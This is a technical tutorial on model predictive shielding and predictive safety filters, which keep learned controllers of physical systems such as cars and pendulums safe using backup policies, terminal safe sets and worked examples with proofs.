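# Backup policies and terminal safe sets in model predictive shielding

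## Why looking a few steps ahead does not guarantee safety

Model predictive shielding keeps a learned controller safe while it runs a physical system such as a car, a drone or a walking robot. Separate software, called the shield, checks each action the learned controller proposes before the system carries it out. It allows the action only if a simpler fallback controller could afterwards bring the system to a state where it can stay safe for ever, such as a car standing still. Otherwise the fallback controller acts instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced the method under this name. Control engineers developed a similar method, the predictive safety filter, which plans a new fallback by optimisation at every step. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats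 model predictive shielding as a variant of that filter that avoids the optimisation by simulating a fixed fallback.

Both methods make up for a weakness of reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This training can produce a robot that runs fast, but it does not guarantee that the robot will never fall over.

A shield must keep the system safe indefinitely, but a computer can predict only a limited number of steps before the next action is due. The obvious check accepts an action if nothing goes wrong within those steps, so it can approve an action that makes a later crash unavoidable. The rest of the theory develops ways to fix this flaw.

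### The setting

The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position and speed. At each time step, a controller picks an *action* u, and the *dynamics*, a function f, give the next state, x′ = f(x, u). A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. The *learned policy* is the one whose actions the shield checks; control papers call it the nominal or performance controller. Bastani makes no assumption about it, so it may be a neural network that nobody can analyse. He does assume that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and that the robot's sensors locate obstacles accurately.

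A state is *safe* if it violates no constraint now, regardless of what happens next. The task is to keep the system in safe states indefinitely while letting the learned policy act as often as possible.

That definition covers only the present. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every constraint but leave no way to avoid a later violation.

### A car and a wall

For example, a car is d metres from a wall and has a whole-number speed v. At each step, d falls by v, and the car's action changes v by between −2 (hardest braking) and +1 (accelerating), though v never drops below 0. The car is safe as long as d is 0 or more, so it may touch the wall but not pass through it.

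The current speed fixes how far the car moves in the coming step, so an action affects the position only one step later. A car at speed 5 that brakes as hard as it can still covers 5 metres, then 3, then 1, and stops after 9. The same sum gives the other stopping distances:

| Speed v | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance in metres | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

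Suppose the car is at (d, v) = (12, 5) and the learned policy, which is rewarded for speed, proposes to accelerate. The next state is (7, 6). A two-step lookahead checks whether the car can get through that state and one more without hitting the wall. Braking from (7, 6) leads to (1, 4), which is still 1 metre short of the wall, so the action passes the check. On the following step, the car travels 4 metres and hits the wall.

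Once the car accelerated at (12, 5), no later action could prevent a crash. From (7, 6), the next position is 1 whatever the action, and the speed is then at least 4. The mistake came two steps before any wall was within the car's reach. Holding the speed at (12, 5) would also have led to a crash, because the car would have reached (7, 5), and it needs 9 metres to stop from speed 5. It had to brake by at least 1 at (12, 5).

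Looking further ahead prevents some crashes but not all of them. A three-step lookahead rejects the acceleration from (12, 5). But it accepts the same action from (15, 5), because the predicted states (10, 6), (4, 4) and (0, 2) are all safe, and the car then hits the wall on the fourth step. For any fixed number of steps, a fast enough car will still be moving when the prediction ends. If the car had a known top speed, a designer could calculate how many steps are enough. But that calculation amounts to checking that the car can stop, and it is simpler to require this directly.

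The repaired check requires the plan to end with the car at rest. Accelerating from (12, 5) now fails because it leads to (7, 6), from which no braking plan stops the car in time. Braking by 1 passes because it leads to (7, 4), and hard braking from there takes the car through (3, 2) to (1, 0). The car can remain stopped there indefinitely, so checking this finite plan is enough to show that the car can stay safe for unlimited time.

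The repair also changes the kind of error that results when the prediction is too short. Suppose the computer has time to simulate only two braking steps. A car at speed 6 needs three to stop, so the check rejects any action that would bring the car to that speed, even with a hundred metres of clear road. The rejection is unnecessary but harmless. Requiring the plan to end at rest prevents the fatal actions that plain lookahead can accept when it simulates too few steps, and the only remaining error is to reject safe actions. Rejecting or altering actions that were in fact safe is called *conservatism*.

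### Invariant sets, the viability kernel and recoverable states

The general theory replaces "at rest" with the broader notion of an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller. The car's parked states form an invariant set under braking but not under a controller that accelerates, so invariance depends on both the set and the controller. Control papers also call this forward or positive invariance.

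A *control invariant set* is a set of states in which some admissible controller, not necessarily a given one, can keep the system forever. Every state in the set therefore has at least one action that leads to a state in the set. One example is the set of all car states where the speed is at most 2 and the distance to the wall in metres is at least the speed. The car can brake from (2, 2) or (1, 1) to (0, 0), and a parked car can stay parked. The set is control invariant even though accelerating could take the car out of it.

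The *viability kernel* is the largest control invariant set inside the safe states. For the car, it consists of the states in which d is at least the stopping distance for v, because no sequence of actions covers less ground than braking as hard as possible. Of the 91 currently safe combinations of a distance from 0 to 12 and a speed from 0 to 6, 57 lie in the kernel. A crash is certain from the other 34. No shield can guarantee safety from outside the kernel, however much computing power it has, but a shield that keeps the system inside the kernel can guarantee safety forever.

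A real shield usually works with only part of the kernel. Its *backup policy* is the fallback controller that takes over when the shield refuses an action. Every fallback plan must end in the *terminal safe set*, a known subset of the safe states from which safety is assured forever. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the shield simulates or plans the fallback. A *recoverable state* is one from which the backup policy reaches the terminal safe set within the horizon without leaving the safe states. In the car example, the backup policy is hard braking and the terminal safe set consists of the parked states. Bastani's comparable resting points for other machines are a walking robot standing upright, a quadcopter hovering in place, and a swimming robot treading water.

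The set of recoverable states depends on these choices. With hard braking and a long enough horizon, every state in the car's kernel is recoverable. If the backup policy brakes by only 1 per step, a car at speed 5 needs 15 metres to stop, so the state (12, 5) is no longer recoverable, although it lies in the kernel.

A check has *recursive feasibility* if, whenever some course of action passes it now, some course of action will pass it at every later step, provided the system takes only approved actions. The two-step lookahead lacks this property. It allows the car to accelerate at (12, 5), which leads to (7, 6), where every action fails the check and the shield can no longer help. The check that requires a stop has the property, because the rest of an approved stopping plan is itself a stopping plan.

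### Where the idea came from

One of the three lines of work that led to the modern methods concerned software upgrades in factories. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described plants that kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could halt production. They proposed the Simplex architecture, which lets new, untrusted control software run the plant alongside a trusted safety unit that can take over. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and planted bugs in it. According to the paper, these changes could improve the control but never degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) studied the control questions the architecture raises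 and applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

The 1995 report divides the states of a plant into operational, hazardous and mishap states, and measures safety by the distance between operational states and mishaps, such as the shortest distance to the edge of a cliff. That distance alone is not enough to judge the safety of anything that moves. A car 7 metres from the wall can stop from speed 4 but not from speed 6.

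The rule that Sha later set out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* does take the motion into account. Before the system executes a command from the complex controller, the monitor checks whether the resulting state would still lie within the stability margin of the simple controller. The monitor rejects the command if the state might fall outside that margin and otherwise allows it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and elaborate, its secondary controller uses control laws first written for the 747, and the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

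This is already how a shield works, but the designer still has the large task of establishing the region from which the simple controller is safe. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) observe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that the original papers, and many recent ones, take a verified simple controller and a correct switching rule as given. Supplying them requires a proof that holds over unlimited time. The usual method computes the set of states the system can reach at each step, until a new set lies wholly inside the earlier ones. It overestimates each set slightly to avoid missing any reachable states, but the overestimates accumulate, so it may never find such a set.

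The second line of work supplied the terminal safe set. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly optimises a plan over a finite horizon, applies the first part of it, measures the new state and plans again. Without further conditions, such a controller may fail to stabilise the system, for much the same reason that the lookahead fails for the car. Keerthi and Gilbert in 1988 and Mayne and Michalska in 1990 required each plan to end exactly at the target state, which is hard to compute for nonlinear systems. In 1993, Michalska and Mayne relaxed this to a region around the target, with a switch to a second controller inside it. Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, removed the switch. Their plans must end in a region that is invariant under a simple linear controller. The scheme never runs this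 controller and uses it only to show that a continuation exists. They proved that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at all later times, given a perfect model and a short enough interval between measurements.

Chen and Allgöwer tested their controller, which uses a terminal region, on an unstable system with two state variables. It worked with a horizon of 1.5 time units. A conventional controller, with no terminal region and no cost on the final state, was unstable at that horizon, and they found by trial and error that 3.5 units was enough. When they instead required plans to end exactly at the target, also with a horizon of 3.5 units, the problem had no solution from four of the six starting states they compared. Chen and Allgöwer aimed for stability and constrained only the actions. Predictive safety filters later used terminal regions to enforce constraints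 on the state.

### Shields as safety games

The word "shield" comes from a third field, the automatic construction of software from logical specifications. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The designer writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold always, next or eventually. They also supply an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment with finitely many states. The method computes a shield from the requirement and the abstraction before the learner takes its first action.

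The computation treats safety as a game. In every round, an imaginary opponent picks what the environment does, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller answers with an action. The controller wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can win against any opponent, and the shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in this region.

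Alshiekh and colleagues consider a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states, and its solution forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. The specification does not include this limit, which follows from the three-second commitment just as the car's stopping distance follows from the limit on its brakes.

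The winning region is the viability kernel of the abstract model, the largest set of safe states in which a controller can keep the system for ever. The game adds only the requirement that the controller succeed whatever the opponent does. The standard way to find the region is to start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove every state from which the controller cannot be sure of staying among those that remain, until a round removes nothing. For the car at speed 6, the smallest remaining distance is 0 metres at the start, 6 after one round, 10 after two, and 12 after three and all later rounds.

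Plain lookahead fails because it stops these elimination rounds too early. A two-step lookahead accepts an action if the next state survives one round, and a three-step lookahead accepts it if the next state survives two. The states left after those rounds still include some from which failure is unavoidable. A check that requires the final state to lie in a terminal safe set accepts only states in the kernel, and a longer horizon lets it accept more of them.

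A shield built on the full winning region interferes as little as the abstraction allows. For each action the shield forbids, Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction, in which that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards. If the real system does something the abstraction excludes, the safety guarantee no longer applies.

The obstacle is the number of states, because elimination has to process every one. A continuous system has infinitely many, so they must first be reduced to a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, a system with two quantities has 10,000 grid points in total, and one with four has 100 million. A drone described by position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate has twelve quantities, three for each, and therefore 10²⁴ grid points. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*,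 put the practical limit for such advance computations at three or four dimensions, unless the designer accepts a crude and restrictive approximation.

Abstraction helps where safety depends on few quantities, as in the water tank. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that the computation their shield requires grows with the specification and the abstract model, and that details irrelevant to safety add nothing to it. Abstraction helps much less for a robot among obstacles, because its own motion and everything around it affect whether it can stop in time. Bastani notes that a shield computed in advance for unfamiliar surroundings must treat the layout of the obstacles as part of the state, which adds many dimensions. Recomputing the shield in each new place would take too long, and for nonlinear systems, coarser models of the dynamics soon accumulate so much error that verification fails even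 where the system is safe.

A running system, however, only has to check whether the next state lies inside the kernel, without computing the whole kernel. One fallback plan from that state to a terminal safe set is enough to prove that it does. The terminal safe set can be small and simple because the plan brings the system to it from states outside it.

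## The shielding check and its proof

Model predictive shielding (MPS) obtains the fallback plan that its check requires with little computation, by simulating one backup policy that the designer fixes in advance.

### The algorithm

Bastani's algorithm runs once per time step. Its inputs are the dynamics f, the learned policy, the backup policy, the safe states, the terminal safe set and the horizon N. From the current state x, it proceeds as follows:

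1. Compute the learned policy's action at x, and use f to predict the next state, x′.
2. If x′ is in the terminal safe set, accept the action.
3. If x′ is not a safe state, refuse the action.
4. Otherwise, replace x′ with the state to which the backup policy would take the system from there, and go back to step 2.
5. If N states have gone through steps 2 and 3 without a verdict, refuse the action.

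If the learned action passes the check, the system executes it. Otherwise, the system executes the backup policy's action at the current state x. Either way, it executes one action and then repeats the procedure from the next state.

Take the car from the previous section, 12 metres from the wall at speed 5. The backup policy is the hardest braking, the terminal safe set consists of the parked states, and N is 4. The check gives these verdicts on the four possible actions:

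| Proposed action | Next state | Simulated braking | Metres needed to stop | Metres left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (7, 6) | (1, 4), (−3, 2) | 12 | 7 | refuse |
| 0 | (7, 5) | (2, 3), (−1, 1) | 9 | 7 | refuse |
| −1 | (7, 4) | (3, 2), (1, 0) | 6 | 7 | accept |
| −2 | (7, 3) | (4, 1), (3, 0) | 4 | 7 | accept |

If the learned policy proposes to accelerate, the shield overrides it and brakes by 2, which takes the car to (7, 3). Braking by 1 would also have been safe, and closer to the proposed action, but MPS selects only between the learned action and the backup action.

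The learned policy can regain control on the next step. From (7, 3) it may hold the car's speed, because the next state, (4, 3), leaves exactly the 4 metres the car needs to stop. It may not accelerate, because the car would need 6 metres to stop from (4, 4). Bastani stresses that a running robot that slows down under the backup policy can run again without first coming to a halt.

The published algorithm evaluates the learned policy twice, once to predict the next state and once to act. This makes no difference if the policy is deterministic. If it is stochastic, as many policies are during training, the algorithm must sample one action and use it in both places, because otherwise the shield could check one action and execute another.

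### The proof

Bastani proves by induction that every state the shielded system visits is safe. The state is recoverable at the start, and whenever it is recoverable at one step, it is also recoverable at the next.

Let y₀ = x, and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the states that the backup policy would produce from x. The state x is recoverable if some y_k with k ≤ N − 1 lies in the terminal safe set and all the states from y₀ to y_k are safe. The algorithm tests whether the predicted state x′ is recoverable. A recoverable state is always safe, because y₀ = x.

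Bastani assumes that the system starts in the terminal safe set, so the first state is recoverable with k = 0.

Suppose the system is in a recoverable state x and the shield accepts the learned action. The system then moves to x′, which the simulation has just shown to be recoverable. The argument does not depend on how the learned policy chose its action.

Suppose instead that the shield rejects the proposed action. The system then moves to y₁, the first state after x on the backup trajectory. Since x is recoverable, that trajectory reaches the terminal safe set at some y_k without leaving the safe states. If k is 1 or more, the states y₁, …, y_k form a shorter backup trajectory that also stays within the safe states, so y₁ is recoverable. If k is 0, then x is already in the terminal safe set, and y₁ is recoverable as long as the backup policy keeps the system in that set.

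The system is therefore recoverable, and so safe, at every step, although no simulation examines more than N states. The argument also establishes recursive feasibility, because in a recoverable state at least the backup policy's action passes the check.

After the shield refuses an action, the system's safety does not depend on the simulation that just failed. At (12, 5), that simulation began at (7, 6), a state the car never enters because it brakes along the path (7, 3), (4, 1), (3, 0) instead. If the shield let the car into (12, 5) by accepting an action, it had already simulated this braking path one step earlier.

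The proof does not require the backup policy to be good. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) gives a similar theorem for safety filters in general, which holds for any fallback policy as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy would keep the system safe. An ineffective fallback makes the filter intervene more often and confines the system to a smaller set of states. Bastani can therefore use a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to bring the robot to rest. If the network would fail, the simulation shows the failure in advance, and the shield rejects the action that would have relied on the network.

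### If the backup policy leaves the terminal safe set

The proof has a gap in the case k = 0. Bastani requires only that the backup policy, started anywhere in the terminal safe set, keeps the system within the safe states forever. Bastani then writes in the proof that a recoverable state "clearly" leads to another recoverable state under the backup policy, but this does not follow from the requirement.

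For a counterexample, let the car's terminal safe set be the single state (9, 5). Hard braking from there leads through (4, 3) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), where the car stays, so the set meets Bastani's requirement. But (4, 3) is not recoverable, because braking from it never brings the car back to (9, 5).

Later papers avoid the problem by stating a stronger condition. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) states that safety relies on the backup policy never taking the system out of the recoverable states. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) requires the system to remain in the terminal safe set as well as remain safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli,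 2026) lists invariance under the backup policy among the assumptions of its theorem.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes invariance part of the definition of a backup policy. Its check tests only whether the simulation ends in the terminal safe set. This also covers a simulation that entered the set earlier, because it cannot leave an invariant set.

Bastani's theorem is nevertheless true as stated, but the induction needs a broader property than recoverability. A state has this property if running the backup policy from it without interruption would keep the system safe forever. Every recoverable state has the property, because the backup policy brings the system safely to the terminal safe set and, by Bastani's requirement, keeps it safe from then on. If the shield accepts an action, the next state is recoverable and so has the property. If the shield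 refuses an action, the backup policy moves the system one step along a trajectory that is safe forever. The rest of that trajectory is also safe, so the next state has the property too. This argument requires only that the backup keep following the same policy that the shield simulated.

Under the weaker requirement, the learned policy can lose control of the system. If the terminal safe set contains only (9, 5), the shield rejects every action from (4, 3) onwards, because the car can never get farther from the wall and so cannot return to (9, 5). The backup policy parks the car and keeps it parked permanently.

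Bastani's terminal safe sets are invariant, though one needs a small repair. The simpler construction uses resting points, which are safe states that some action leaves unchanged. The backup policy applies that action to keep the system there.

A balanced pole also has a resting point, but the slightest push would topple the pole. For such systems, Bastani surrounds each resting point with a region that is invariant under a stabilising controller designed for that point. The terminal safe set is the union of these regions, and the backup policy always uses the controller of the nearest resting point. The proof relies on each state in the union lying in the region of its nearest resting point. But a state could lie in the region around one point while being nearer to another, whose region does not contain it.

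The fix is to choose a resting point whose region contains the state and keep using it, since each region is invariant under its own controller. Li and Bastani's backup controller works similarly. When it takes over, it stores a target resting point and the region around it, then keeps steering towards that target on later steps.

### Short horizons and time-outs

The proof requires every action that the check accepts to be safe. Refusing a safe action by mistake does not affect the proof, because the shield then uses the backup action, which is also safe. The shield can therefore refuse any action that it has not shown to be safe.

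A horizon that is too short produces refusals of this kind. The algorithm examines N states, the first of which is the predicted state itself, so it simulates only N − 1 useful braking steps. On the grid of distances up to 12 and speeds up to 6, the car's viability kernel has 57 states, and the number of them that the check can recognise as recoverable grows with N:

| Horizon N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
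|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable states | 13 | 36 | 52 | 57 | 57 |

The proof holds for every column. With N = 1, only the parked states are recoverable, so a car that starts parked will never move. With N = 4, the car can drive, but the shield refuses any speed above 6, however far away the wall is. On an open road, a car whose learned policy always accelerates would reach speed 6, have its next acceleration refused, slow to 4 under the backup policy, and climb back through 5 to 6. These refusals are unnecessary, but they do not endanger the car.

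Goodall and Belardinelli use the same type of check for systems whose dynamics the shield has to learn. They note that their safety proof does not depend on N. A longer horizon takes more computation, roughly in proportion to N. It can also make the shield less restrictive, but only up to a point, after which increasing N has no significant effect. For the car on this grid, that point is N = 4.

The same reasoning applies when a simulation runs out of time. Bastani suggests stopping the simulation and rejecting the proposed action. The time-out must leave enough of the time step to compute the backup action and send it to the motors, because the proof assumes that the backup action arrives on time.

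Simulating a single policy is usually fast. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, the MPS check took 1.3 milliseconds on average for a small robot, which ran the check every 100 milliseconds and simulated its backup policy 12 seconds ahead. The check took 2.6 milliseconds on average for a car model with eight state variables, which ran it every 50 milliseconds and simulated 3 seconds ahead. Both averages are far below the time between checks, but a guarantee depends on the slowest check, so even a fast shield needs a time-out.

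### Conditions on the physical system

The remaining premises concern the system that the shield protects, including its starting state. The algorithm tests the predicted next state, not the current one, so it gives no warning if the system can no longer be kept safe. From (7, 6), the shield rejects every proposal and brakes as hard as it can, but the system still hits the wall. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) includes a starting condition in its general statement about safety filters, requiring the system to begin inside the invariant set that the fallback policy induces.

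Bastani requires a start in the terminal safe set, which is stricter than necessary because the induction can begin from any recoverable state. The system sometimes stays safe even when it starts outside the recoverable states. With a backup policy that brakes by only 1 per step, (12, 5) is not recoverable. If the learned policy proposes braking by 2, the check accepts the action, because the next state is (7, 3), where the backup needs only 6 metres to stop. The guarantee applies from then on. If the learned policy never brakes harder than the backup, the car hits the wall.

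The model's predictions must also be exact for both the proposed action and the whole fallback that follows. Suppose the shield, with hard braking as its backup, lets the car brake by 1 at (12, 5), and the car reaches (7, 4). If the brakes then deliver only half the braking the model predicts, the car passes through (3, 3) and (0, 2) and hits the wall. A 2-metre error in the measured distance would also be enough to cause a crash, because the approved plan stops the car only 1 metre short. Shields for imperfect models add margins or guarantee safety only with high probability.

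The set of safe states must also stay the same, or at least change in a way the shield can predict. If another vehicle pulls into the space where the car was going to stop, the plan the shield approved is no longer safe.

Bastani's theorem covers only the states at the sampling instants. That is enough for the car and the wall, because the car is closest to the wall at the end of each step. But a car at speed 5 moves from 12 metres from the wall to 7 in a single step, and a check of those two positions would miss a narrow post at 10 metres. Kim and colleagues address this by restating MPS in continuous time. The learned policy acts for one update interval, the backup policy acts afterwards, and the entire predicted path must lie within the safe states. A computer can check only finitely many points on that path, so in practice the designer must space them closely or keep some extra distance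 from the obstacles.

Outside a simulator, a designer has to establish most of these premises separately. Before a controller that plans with a learned model of its surroundings can rely on a shield, its designer must show that the observations are trustworthy, that the shield has the authority to intervene, and that it responds quickly enough for the physical hazard (*Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

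### The cart-pole experiment

Bastani tested the method in simulation on the cart-pole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. The action is the cart's acceleration. The learned policy, a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units, had to move the cart to the right at a speed of 0.1. A state counted as safe if the pole was within 0.15 radians (about 8.6 degrees) of upright.

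In the backup policy, a second network of the same design steered the cart and pole towards rest, and a stabilising controller took over near a resting point. The horizon was N = 100. Bastani trained both networks on runs of 200 steps and compared three controllers: the learned policy alone, the shielded policy, and a shield without the recovery network, which could accept an action only if the next state was already in the terminal safe set. The results are averages over 100 random runs.

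In runs of 200 steps, all three controllers had a safety score of 100%. The cart moved farthest under the learned policy alone and less far under the shielded policy. It hardly moved under the shield without the recovery network, because that shield could not let it leave the terminal safe set even briefly.

Bastani then ran the same networks for 1,000 steps without retraining them. Both shielded versions stayed at 100% safety. The learned policy still covered a good distance, but its safety score fell to nearly zero. It had the same weakness as a short lookahead, because training on 200 steps did not reward the policy for ending in a state from which it could keep the pole balanced. Some of the shield's interventions in the shorter runs may therefore have looked needless only because the run ended before the pole would have fallen.

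The near-zero score seems inconsistent with Bastani's definition of it as the share of visited states that are safe. A policy that keeps the pole up for its first 200 steps should score at least 20% over 1,000 steps if the starting states are similar. The figure would make more sense as the share of runs without a violation. Under either definition, only the unshielded policy failed.

The 100% score was measured and does not follow from the theorem. Bastani computed the stable regions around the resting points using a polynomial approximation of the cart-pole's dynamics. He acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not hold with this approximation, but he expects the approximation to be accurate enough in practice.

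Goodall and Belardinelli later ran MPS on ten simulated tasks, including two versions of the cart-pole. Its safety probability, averaged over five training runs, was 1.000 on every task. The conditions were favourable, since MPS had exact knowledge of the dynamics and there was no noise or disturbance. In the cart-pole version that rewards a speed of 0.1, MPS had an average return of 43. Two learning methods that limit violations only on average had returns of 152 and 171, with safety probabilities of 0.980 and 0.811.

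A shield can also get a perfect safety score by never letting the learned policy act. On a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli's own shield scored 1.000 by intervening at every step.

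## Planning the fallback by optimisation

Model predictive shielding checks only one fallback, the path its fixed backup policy would follow, and chooses between the proposed action and the backup policy's action. At every step, a *predictive safety filter* (PSF) instead searches the possible plans of N actions for one that ends in the terminal safe set and whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. It executes that first action and searches again from the next state.

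Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger, control engineers at ETH Zurich, developed the filter in 2018. Their first version, in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, was for linear systems, in which each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the current state and action. That version already planned routes to known safe states while the system was running, according to *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021). Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) then extended the method to nonlinear systems, under its present name, in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*.

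They point out that the filter has an easier task than the learned policy because it only has to keep the system safe, not control it well. The proposals can also come from a person, as in their example of a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver.

### The optimisation problem

Let x be the current state and u_L the action the learned policy proposes. The filter chooses N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1}, and the model f turns them into predicted states x₀, …, x_N. The problem is to

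minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to these constraints, the middle three for every i from 0 to N − 1:

- x₀ = x
- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- x_i is a safe state
- u_i is an action the system can carry out
- x_N lies in the terminal safe set.

The double bars stand for the distance between two actions. If some valid plan starts with the proposed action u_L, the smallest distance is zero and the filter applies u_L unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest action that starts a valid plan. The published problem adds a constraint that confines the plan to states and actions for which the model is known to be exact.

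The problem is *feasible* if at least one plan meets all the constraints, and the states from which it is feasible form the *feasible set*. This set corresponds to the recoverable states in MPS, but a state qualifies more easily because any successful plan is enough, whereas MPS requires the fixed backup policy to succeed. For example, if the car's backup policy brakes by only 1 per step, (12, 5) is not recoverable in MPS, but it is feasible because the filter can find a plan that brakes harder.

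The objective covers only the first action. The other N − 1 actions prove that the system can still reach the terminal safe set. The filter normally does not execute them because it replans one step later.

Suppose the learned policy proposes +1 at (12, 5), with the parked states as the terminal safe set and N = 4. The car can stop in time only if it brakes at once, by 1 or by 2. The filter applies −1 because it is closer to +1 than −2 is, whereas MPS applies its backup action, −2.

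The difference grows over several steps. If the learned policy proposes +1 every time, the car moves as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | (12, 5) | (7, 3) | (4, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| PSF | (12, 5) | (7, 4) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Under MPS the car brakes harder than it needs to, speeds up when the shield accepts the next proposal, and has to brake again. Under the filter it slows down steadily and reaches the wall two steps sooner, but it has less room to spare on the way. After the first step, the car is 7 metres from the wall and needs 6 metres to stop under the filter, compared with 4 under MPS. An error in the model or in the measured distance is therefore more dangerous under the filter.

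With several actuators, the "closest" safe action depends on how the designer weighs a change in one against a change in another, such as a degree of steering against a given amount of throttle. The closest safe action is also not always the best one for the learned policy's goal, so a planner that maximised the reward might choose a different action.

### Recursive feasibility with an invariant terminal set

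The filter can help only while its optimisation problem has a solution. If the model is exact and the terminal safe set is invariant under some terminal controller κ, a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger give this standard model predictive control argument in *Predictive control barrier functions*.

Suppose the filter has found a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} with predicted states x₀, …, x_N. It applies u₀, and the system moves to x₁. The filter can then form a plan for the next step by dropping u₀ and appending κ(x_N), the action that the terminal controller would take at the last planned state.

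This new plan meets every constraint. It starts at the system's current state, x₁. The states x₁, …, x_{N−1} are safe because the old plan required it, and x_N is safe because the terminal safe set contains only safe states. The new last state, f(x_N, κ(x_N)), is in the terminal safe set because κ keeps the system in that set. The system can carry out the old actions, and the designer must choose κ so that the system can also carry out the appended action, κ(x_N).

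The filter may find a plan whose first action is closer to the next proposal, but it can always use this one. So if the problem is feasible at the start, it stays feasible, and every state the system visits is safe. For the car at (12, 5), one valid plan is −1, −2, −2, 0. After the first action the car is at (7, 4), where −2, −2, 0, 0 is valid.

The argument holds for any plan that meets the constraints, so a solver that runs out of time can return a suboptimal one. The only harm is that the action may differ from the proposed one more than necessary. As in Chen and Allgöwer's scheme, the terminal controller must exist but never has to run.

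### A terminal set that the system may leave

Like Bastani, Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the terminal controller in their nonlinear filter keeps the system in safe states for ever, and they let the system leave the terminal safe set. The appended action may therefore take the system outside that set, so the extended plan may be invalid and the problem with horizon N may have no solution.

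Their algorithm deals with this by shortening the horizon:

1. Try to solve the problem with the full horizon N. If this succeeds, apply the first action of the plan and record the time.
2. If it fails, let j be the number of steps since the last success. If j is less than N, solve the problem with horizon N − j and apply the first action.
3. If j is N or more, apply the terminal controller's action.

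The problem in step 2 always has a feasible solution. One step after the last success, the remaining N − 1 actions of the old plan still lead to the terminal safe set, so they are a feasible solution for horizon N − 1. The solver may pick a different plan, but that plan also ends in the set, and one step later its remaining N − 2 actions are a feasible solution to the next problem. After N steps without a new success, the system is in the terminal safe set, where the terminal controller keeps it safe for ever. The objective stays the same, so the filter follows the proposals as closely as it can even with a shortened horizon.

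In the earlier car example, the terminal safe set is the single state (9, 5) and the terminal controller brakes hard. Braking from that state is safe but takes the car out of the set immediately. Suppose the horizon N is 2 and the car starts at (19, 5). The only valid plan is to hold the speed for two steps, so the car moves to (14, 5). It cannot be at (9, 5) exactly two steps later, so the full problem is infeasible. With horizon 1, the filter holds the speed again and the car reaches (9, 5). The full problem is still infeasible there, so the terminal controller takes over and the car stops at the wall.

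MPS does not need such a device, because its check accepts a simulation that enters the terminal safe set at any step up to the horizon. The filter's problem constrains where the system is after exactly N steps. If the set is invariant, this makes no difference, because a system that arrives early can stay in it.

### The pendulum experiment

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum whose terminal safe set has this weakness. The set contains the states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and turns at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller switches the motor off.

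At the corner of the set, the pendulum is at 30 degrees and moving outwards at 30 degrees per second. One time step of 0.05 seconds takes it to 31.5 degrees, outside the set. No controller can prevent this, because in the simulated dynamics the motor changes the speed first and the angle only one step later. Leaving the set does no harm, since gravity has already turned the pendulum back by then, and friction brings it to rest. But a 20-step plan that ends in this corner cannot be extended by another step without leaving the set. Another 20-step plan may exist, but the proof does not guarantee one, so the algorithm needs the shorter horizons.

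The task was to swing the pendulum from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, while keeping the angle between −60 and 185 degrees, so it could overshoot the top by at most 5 degrees. The motor could exert at most 0.6 newton metres of torque. Holding the pendulum horizontal takes about 0.74, so the motor could not lift it directly and had to build up a swing. The learned policy applied full torque in one direction and then the other, and learning consisted of finding when to switch.

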